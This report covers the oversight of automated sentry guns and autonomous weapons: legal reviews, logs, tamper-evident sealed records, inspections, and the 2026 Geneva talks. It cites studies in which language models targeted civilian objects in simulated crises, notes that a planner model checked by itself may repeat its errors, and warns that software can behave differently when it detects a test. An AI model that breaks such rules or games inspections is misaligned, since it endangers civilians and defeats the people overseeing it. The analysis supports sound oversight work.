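*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal from November, goes much further. It would have machines execute whole rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent as clauses reviewed by a legal officer. Its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Rules such as a waiting time or a boundary would translate easily. A rule that allows force against "hostile intent" would still need an input like the threat flag, which would be a guess even though the clause was exact.

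### Language models and written rules

Rules of engagement are written in ordinary language, so a language model can take them as input without a programmer first translating them into code. Several recent studies have tested models' knowledge of such rules and whether the models follow them.

Language models answer questions about the rules fairly accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, with GPT-4o scoring highest and Gemini 2.5 scoring 94.1%. But a model that picks the right answer from three options may still break the rule when it has to act. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach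 rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by asking for a course of action in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92.0% of the instances where a legal limit applied. Three small models that could run on a laptop complied in 31.0% to 38.5%, and compressing one of them to save memory cut its score from 31.0% to 7.5%. Most violations happened because the model had not recognised that a limit applied. The monitors have a related problem, since a rule about hospitals has no effect if no input identifies the building as a hospital.

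The scores are approximate because three language models assigned them, using checklists from military lawyers, and all three were also among the models tested. The best current models are newer than any in these studies and would probably do better. The small models matter more for a gun at a remote post, because its link to a larger computer may fail.

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a perimeter defence. Four small language models controlled drones and ground robots at a simulated checkpoint. For each command, the system looked up the three most relevant rules, such as verifying the identity of a vehicle's occupants before escalating, and added them to the model's instructions. Gemma-2B succeeded every time, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed every test with an unknown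 vehicle.

Each model received only ten commands, so even Gemma's perfect score only supports a failure rate below about 26%. The "judge" that checked every plan before the robots moved was the same model with different instructions, so it might well repeat the planner's mistakes, much as the Vincennes crew repeated the F-14 label. A strict check of whether the robots had carried out the required actions and kept every rule avoided this problem, and Gemma passed that too.

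A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a 20-second wait, so a gun does not need a language model for that. A model would be more useful for talking to the intruder in his language and answering his questions, while the small program, which has been proved correct, kept sole control of the trigger.

### What a log has to record

After a shooting, an investigator needs to reconstruct both what the gun did and what the person at the fence could have perceived. A log entry that reads only "warning issued" is not enough. The following entries would let the investigator check the warning properly.

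| Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Raw pictures and other sensor readings | Whether the person was armed and still advancing |
| Every label, with the readings behind it | Why the software matched the profile or turned on the threat flag |
| The wording, language, volume, start and end of the warning | Whether it was complete, and who would have understood it |
| Sound from a microphone near the warning line | Whether the loudspeaker worked and someone there could have heard it |
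| The person's position and speed throughout | How long they had and how they reacted |
| The operator's screen and every button press | What the operator knew when approving the shot |
| The software version, waiting time and control mode, and who last changed them | Whether the approved rules were in force |
| The time and direction of each shot | Whether the gun fired before the wait was over |

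All the devices have to share a clock. If the loudspeaker's clock is five seconds behind the camera's, a 15-second wait appears in the log as 20 seconds. Kekatos and colleagues describe a similar problem in their monitor. If one action makes several facts true at once but the log gives them successive times, the time limits drift without anyone noticing.

The log should also record encounters that end without a shot. Investigators could estimate how well the warnings in Baghdad worked only because they knew the soldiers had turned back 15 to 30 cars before Calipari's arrived. If an army records only shootings, it can't tell whether a warning fails once in ten approaches or once in a thousand.

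The owner of a gun has a reason to delete or alter embarrassing records. One protection is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry must also alter all the later ones to hide the change. Sending a copy of each entry to a different office as events happen makes tampering much harder to hide. At Lohatla, a reliable record would have shown whether the gun fired for an eighth of a second or emptied its magazines.

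A complete log can establish that the sound reached the warning line, but not that the man there was listening or knew the order was meant for him.

### Legal review before use and after changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not set out a method, and the state does not have to publish the result or involve outsiders. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

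Lawyers reviewing a new rifle can concentrate on what the bullet does, but for an automated gun they also need to know how often it makes mistakes, under what conditions, and where the army plans to put it. A camera that misreads one person in a hundred might be acceptable on an empty, fenced strip but unlawful beside a village path. The lawyers need the trial results because otherwise they have only the manufacturer's description to review.

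The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review whenever a weapon is modified after its first. That was manageable when modifying a gun meant fitting a new barrel, but software may change every month. Rerunning the proof on a small state machine takes very little time. Repeating 30,000 field trials takes most of a year, so an army would probably run recordings of earlier approaches through the new software instead. This can show whether an updated camera program makes new mistakes on old scenes, but not how people will react to a new warning.

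An officer can cut the waiting time from 20 seconds to five in a settings menu without changing the program. The proof still holds with the new number, but the person at the fence has a quarter of the time to respond. The lawyers reviewing the weapon should therefore treat such settings as part of it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests registering the exact state of the software that passed review. A later check would detect any change, and the system's permission to operate would then lapse or be restricted. An altered gun could still operate until the next check, so it makes sense to check a sentry gun every time somebody switches it on.

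A weapon that goes on learning after activation has no fixed state to register. The ICRC argues that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its user can no longer understand or predict what it will do, and wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Demmick and Fornoff proposed the milder safeguard of keeping newly learned behaviour from affecting safety functions until somebody had validated it. Their presentation also classed machine learning as "Non-Verifiable". A companion version, *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018), listed the lack of guidance on safety testing for autonomous functions as a critical gap.

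### The American directive

The most detailed public rules on testing and approval are probably those in the Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to a June 2026 letter from US Senator Gallego (2026), the current procedures are meant to ensure that the weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow somebody to terminate an engagement. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, with listed exceptions. Three must approve it again before the armed forces field it, but at that stage the official in charge of acquisition replaces the one in charge of research. As before 2023, the exceptions include supervised defences of bases but not a gun that selects people.

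The requirement also covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a gun like the Super aEgis II would seem to need approval even if its owner always required an operator's consent to fire. Practice may be looser, since Just Security, a legal affairs site, notes that the armed forces field some weapons capable of fully autonomous operation as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

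Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old version of the directive required a review without explaining how to get one, and that the 2023 revision explained how. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks, but accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process. Outsiders have had little chance to judge how well that process works because the Pentagon has kept quiet about its reviews, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October.

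The rules may soon change again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The department does not seem to have announced a new version since the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Gallego worries that a quick rewrite could shorten testing, which is a reasonable concern because even a modest claim about reliability requires many trials.

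### Whether software is easier to inspect than a soldier

Supporters of these weapons, including Arkin, argue that software can be more trustworthy than soldiers because people can inspect it. Nobody can inspect a soldier's mind to check that he will wait 20 seconds, and even his honest account of a shooting may be wrong. On the Vincennes, a crew member sincerely reported that an aircraft was descending when it was not.

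The argument is right about the order and timing of the steps. The proof above covers every possible approach, and no amount of training gives that assurance about a guard. An investigator can also replay a recorded encounter through the software with one thing changed, such as a warning five seconds earlier, and see whether the gun would still have fired, whereas a guard can only guess what he would have done.

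The argument is weaker for the judgments that decide whether someone is a threat. An engineer can read every number inside an image classifier and still not know why it mistook a spade for a rifle. But testers can show it a million pictures, which they can't do with a guard, so software keeps some advantage. A fair comparison would show guards and software the same recordings of people approaching and count the errors each makes. Even that would leave out what a guard can learn by talking to someone.

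Software errors also spread differently from human ones. If 100 guards each misjudge 1% of the harmless people they meet, their mistakes will partly differ, so a second guard often catches what the first missed. But 100 guns running the same program are all likely to misjudge the same person in a raincoat, so checking with a second gun adds almost nothing. A faulty update can put the same error into every gun overnight, although a correction can reach them just as fast.

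Being able to inspect a gun's software is an advantage only if someone does it. A commander can question a human guard directly, but an army that buys an automated gun may not receive the source code or anyone able to read it. The army can make both a condition of the purchase, along with the right to rerun the proof and the trials after each update.

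## Whether other states can check that the rules are in force

A country whose neighbour installs sentry guns along their border has to judge whether the rules are in force from what it can see and hear, what the neighbour chooses to disclose, and any inspections the two governments have agreed on. It cannot require the source code as a condition of purchase, as an army buying the guns can, even though its farmers and soldiers are the people the guns are most likely to shoot.

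### Two settings on the same turret

Inspectors could examine a Super aEgis II's barrel, cameras and loudspeaker without learning whether the gun would wait for an operator's approval before firing. Human approval and automatic fire are settings on the same machine. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write that changing from one to the other could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They note that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because most such vehicles have no room for a driver.

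They consider it virtually impossible to prove that a program has no automatic option, and they expect armies to find any attempt at proof far too intrusive. The dispute over the SGR-A1 sentry gun supports their view, since no outsider could confirm or refute Samsung's denial that the gun had such an option.

An inspection can also be out of date by the next day, because the owner can load new software. Suppose a garrison runs its gun in automatic mode on 10 nights a year. Inspectors who arrive unannounced on two random nights have about a 5% chance of finding the gun in that mode. They would need about 25 visits a year for a 50% chance, assuming nobody resets the gun between their arrival and the inspection.

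Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful about detecting large projects, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing that a state would struggle to hide. This argument is more convincing for a swarm of aircraft than for a turret. A gun that already finds, follows and aims at people needs little further development to fire automatically, and its owner could test that mode on a closed range.

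The governments negotiating in Geneva have partly avoided the problem by defining these weapons by what they can do. Their expert group's report of September 2026 covers a system that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and no intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair said for the record that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. A Super aEgis II would therefore seem to count even if its owner always required human approval to fire. Inspectors would not need to know which mode the gun was set to, and a sales brochure advertising the automatic mode might be enough evidence, but they could still miss a mode that had been kept secret.

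The definition also covers a "combination" of weapons and components that operate together. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the weapon that fires may change with the circumstances. Inspectors at the turret might find only motors and a firing circuit, because the relevant software could be running in a building miles away.

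### Sealing a record of every shot

Because it is so hard to prove in advance how a gun will behave, Gubrud and Altmann propose that its owner keep a record of each engagement as proof of what happened. The record would include the pictures on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. When the operator gave the command to fire, a device on the console would calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole record, and store it with the time. They call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public. If anyone later changed a single bit of the record, the hash would no longer match.

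The army would keep the records, and an international organisation would collect the hashes and times at regular inspections. If a neighbouring state alleged that the gun had killed somebody without human approval, the organisation could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

A second glass box on the gun would detect each shot and receive the code for that engagement from the console. If the gun shot someone, inspectors could compare the two boxes.

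| Box on the console | Box on the gun | What inspectors could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Command at 03:00:10.0 | Shot at 03:00:10.4, with the matching code | Somebody gave a command at the console before the shot |
| Command at 03:00:10.0 | Shot at 03:00:09.2, with the matching code | The gun fired before the command |
| Nothing | Shot at 03:00:10.4, without a code | The gun fired without a command from that console |

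The two clocks have to agree to within a fraction of a second, or the first case could look like the second.

An army would give up less secrecy under the scheme than by handing over its software. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the times would show when the army's guns fired, which could help someone planning a raid. The army would also have to register all its remotely operated weapons, which would reveal how many it had.

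A hash proves that nobody has altered a record since the gun fired, but not that the operator looked at the picture before approving the shot. The video would at least show how long he took to approve it. An unregistered gun would leave no record.

The proposal is also designed to check human approval, not warnings. The sealed record covers a period "immediately prior to" the command to fire, which could easily leave out a challenge and a 20-second wait. To check a graduated response, the record would have to start when the sensors first detected the person, which could be nearly eight minutes earlier for someone walking in from 800 metres. The boxes would also have to seal records of encounters that ended without a shot.

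### Opening the logs after a shooting

Sealed records help outsiders only if the owner opens them. A thermal video of a shooting might reveal how far the camera can see, where its blind spots are and how long the operator usually waits before firing. A government would be especially reluctant to show such a video to the neighbour the gun is meant to guard against.

Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal selected details to the organisation's inquiry. The army would have to prepare for this before sealing a video, because blanking out part of it afterwards changes its hash. It could split the sound, the pictures and the button presses into pieces a few seconds long, hash each piece separately, and then seal the list of hashes. After a shooting it could release the sound of the warning and the time of the shot but withhold the thermal pictures, and inspectors could still confirm that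 the released pieces were genuine. They could also see which pieces were missing and ask why.

A government could refuse to release anything or say that it had lost the record. The hash would prove that a record had existed, which would make the excuse embarrassing, but some governments would accept the embarrassment.

### Demonstrations and limits that people can see

An owner could instead invite foreign officers to watch volunteers walk up to an unloaded gun. The officers would learn whether the gun challenges people, in which languages and how loudly, and whether it stands down when the volunteers turn back. The owner could keep the camera's full range secret by having the volunteers start well within it.

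A demonstration covers one gun with one set of settings on one day. Software can also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's did in its diesel cars. Visitors could reduce this risk by choosing the gun and the hour themselves. They could also take a hash of the software, without having to read the code, and use it to check on a later visit whether the software has changed.

Warnings are easier to check than an operator's approval because they are meant for people outside the fence. A neighbouring state with a camera and microphone on its own side of the border could record whether a loudspeaker warning came before the gunfire, and by how many seconds, without the owner's permission. This works only if the equipment is recording when an intruder comes. A survivor can also describe the warning but cannot know whether an operator approved the shot.

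An army loses little by publishing what its warning sounds like and what people should do when they hear it. Publishing how long the gun waits after the warning before firing is riskier, because a raider who knows that it waits 20 seconds can plan to run 100 metres in that time. But a patient observer could probably time the wait anyway.

Other states can check limits on visible features without inspecting the software. Checking them does not show which mode a gun is in, but the limits reduce the harm if it is in the wrong one.

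- **Fixed mounting.** A gun that turns full circle and is effective to 800 metres covers about 200 hectares. Steel stops that restrict it to a 60-degree arc reduce that to about 34. Inspectors can see the stops, and a gun bolted to concrete cannot follow anyone into a village.
- **Range.** A smaller calibre shortens the distance at which the gun is effective. At 300 metres, the same arc covers less than five hectares, but the army also gives up the ability to stop a distant sniper.
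- **Fencing.** A neighbour can photograph a fence and signs from its own side. The fence has to enclose the ground that the gun covers, since a fence around the turret alone protects only the turret.
- **Ammunition.** If inspectors seal a box of 100 rounds and later find 77, the log should contain a burst of 23. This makes ammunition a check on the log as well as a limit on the shooting. It also tells an enemy how soon the gun will run out, so an army that expects a mass assault is unlikely to agree.

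For a gun on a quiet border, steel stops, a fence and a loudspeaker would reveal almost nothing secret, because anyone with binoculars can already see them.

### Bans that work with few or no inspectors

Many rules on weapons have little or no verification. Gubrud and Altmann list bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. None of these bans has any compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them, probably in part because they would gain little military advantage by cheating. By that reasoning, states would be most likely to obey a ban on automatic fire at people where waiting for an operator puts defenders at almost no disadvantage, such as at a fence in peacetime, and least likely where they fear a mass assault.

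The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions go further by requiring members to punish violations at home and report on the weapons they are destroying, and by providing for inquiries into suspected breaches. A civil-society project, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, does much of the outside checking. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann called it the de facto verification mechanism. They want a similar body for autonomous weapons. The chemical weapons ban, by contrast, has a permanent organisation with its own inspectors.

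Outsiders can monitor mines because mines leave evidence. Deminers dig them up, and weapons experts identified the mines in Iran in March 2026 without access to any American records. If a member of the mine ban lays a new anti-personnel mine, the mine is evidence of a breach. A bullet from a sentry gun, however, looks the same whether or not an operator approved the shot. Civil-society monitors could learn a good deal about whether warnings succeed by counting the dead along a fence, interviewing survivors and photographing the signs, but they would need something like the sealed records to establish who or what had decided to fire.

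The mine ban also shows that monitoring cannot stop a government that wants a weapon from leaving the treaty that bans it. Five states have left the mine ban since 2025, all openly and with notice. Monitoring may still help to expose secret breaches.

### What the Geneva drafts ask of states

The expert group had been working on a text since 2024. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft of 18 December, contained several limits that matter to a perimeter defence. Under the draft, states should be able to deactivate their weapons in time, or fit them with mechanisms that destroy, deactivate or neutralise them. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and keep the weapons within a defined perimeter. They should also use the weapons only against military objects, which, read literally, would rule out using them against people. States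 would have to investigate incidents that might have broken the law, but only through their own internal mechanisms.

The draft required compliance with the existing rules on precautions in attack, which include the duty to give effective advance warning. It did not itself mention warnings or logs.

By July 2026, according to the ICRC, the group's draft required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which came closer to requiring a log. But the draft no longer included the limit on targets, and it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC therefore proposed to prohibit developing or using systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same test that the 1997 mine ban applies to mines.

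The final text was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that it affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that states including Russia and the United States insisted on cuts. These cuts removed references to traceability, predictability, reliability, explainability, design and development, and narrowed the text's scope from all international law to the laws of war. The text therefore has little bearing on a gun that shoots smugglers at a peacetime border, where human rights law sets stricter rules.

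A paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems was also deleted. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The deletion would make checking harder, because inspectors can search factories and depots for weapons that are illegal to make or own, but may have nothing to investigate under a rule that covers only use until a weapon has been used.

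The deactivation clause may not have survived either. In December it had been one of the measures on applying human control in practice. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the week after the report's adoption, Panama's delegate regretted the loss of those measures. France listed the review of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and testing among the topics still missing or in need of work. The United States agreed that the group had not settled when and how states should review modified systems, which leaves open whether a software update to a sentry gun needs a new legal review.

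### The decision of 21 November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this text. According to Human Rights Watch's account of the September talks, 70 of the 128 members already supported negotiating binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

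JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted that it was not a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

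Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside this convention, as supporters of the mine ban did after the 1996 protocol disappointed them. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, as they did with the mine ban. South Korea argued in September for staying within the convention so that the major states take part.

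### Existing law or a new treaty

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its delegate in Geneva wanted the group to explain how existing rules apply, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they follow them. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument, and put on record that nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

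A reasonable argument for this position is that only the owner has the software, the trial results and the orders, so only a national review can examine the gun thoroughly. If inspectors cannot find a hidden mode, a treaty that forbids it would restrain only honest states.

Most governments in Geneva replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Existing law is also hard for outsiders to apply, because its exceptions depend on the circumstances. A neighbouring state that could prove a gun fired without a challenge would still need to know what the commander knew at the time. National reviews do not help the neighbour if the results stay secret. If automatic fire at people were banned without exception, the neighbour would only have to establish whether a human had chosen the target and approved the shot.

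Treaty supporters are right that a clear limit is easier to check, but other states would still need evidence that it was being followed. If a treaty banned automatic fire but did not require sealed records, outsiders would be roughly where they were with the SGR-A1, left with an accusation and a denial. The September text contains neither the ban nor the traceability requirement that might have led to such records.

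States could start keeping sealed records without waiting for a treaty. Gubrud and Altmann note that the records would also let a state refute false accusations, which should appeal to a government that trusts its own reviews. Turkey's objection would not rule out the scheme, because the glass boxes use public software and the gun's code stays with its owner. The scheme would also fit the voluntary exchanges the United States proposed, although a government could stop taking part whenever a record became embarrassing.
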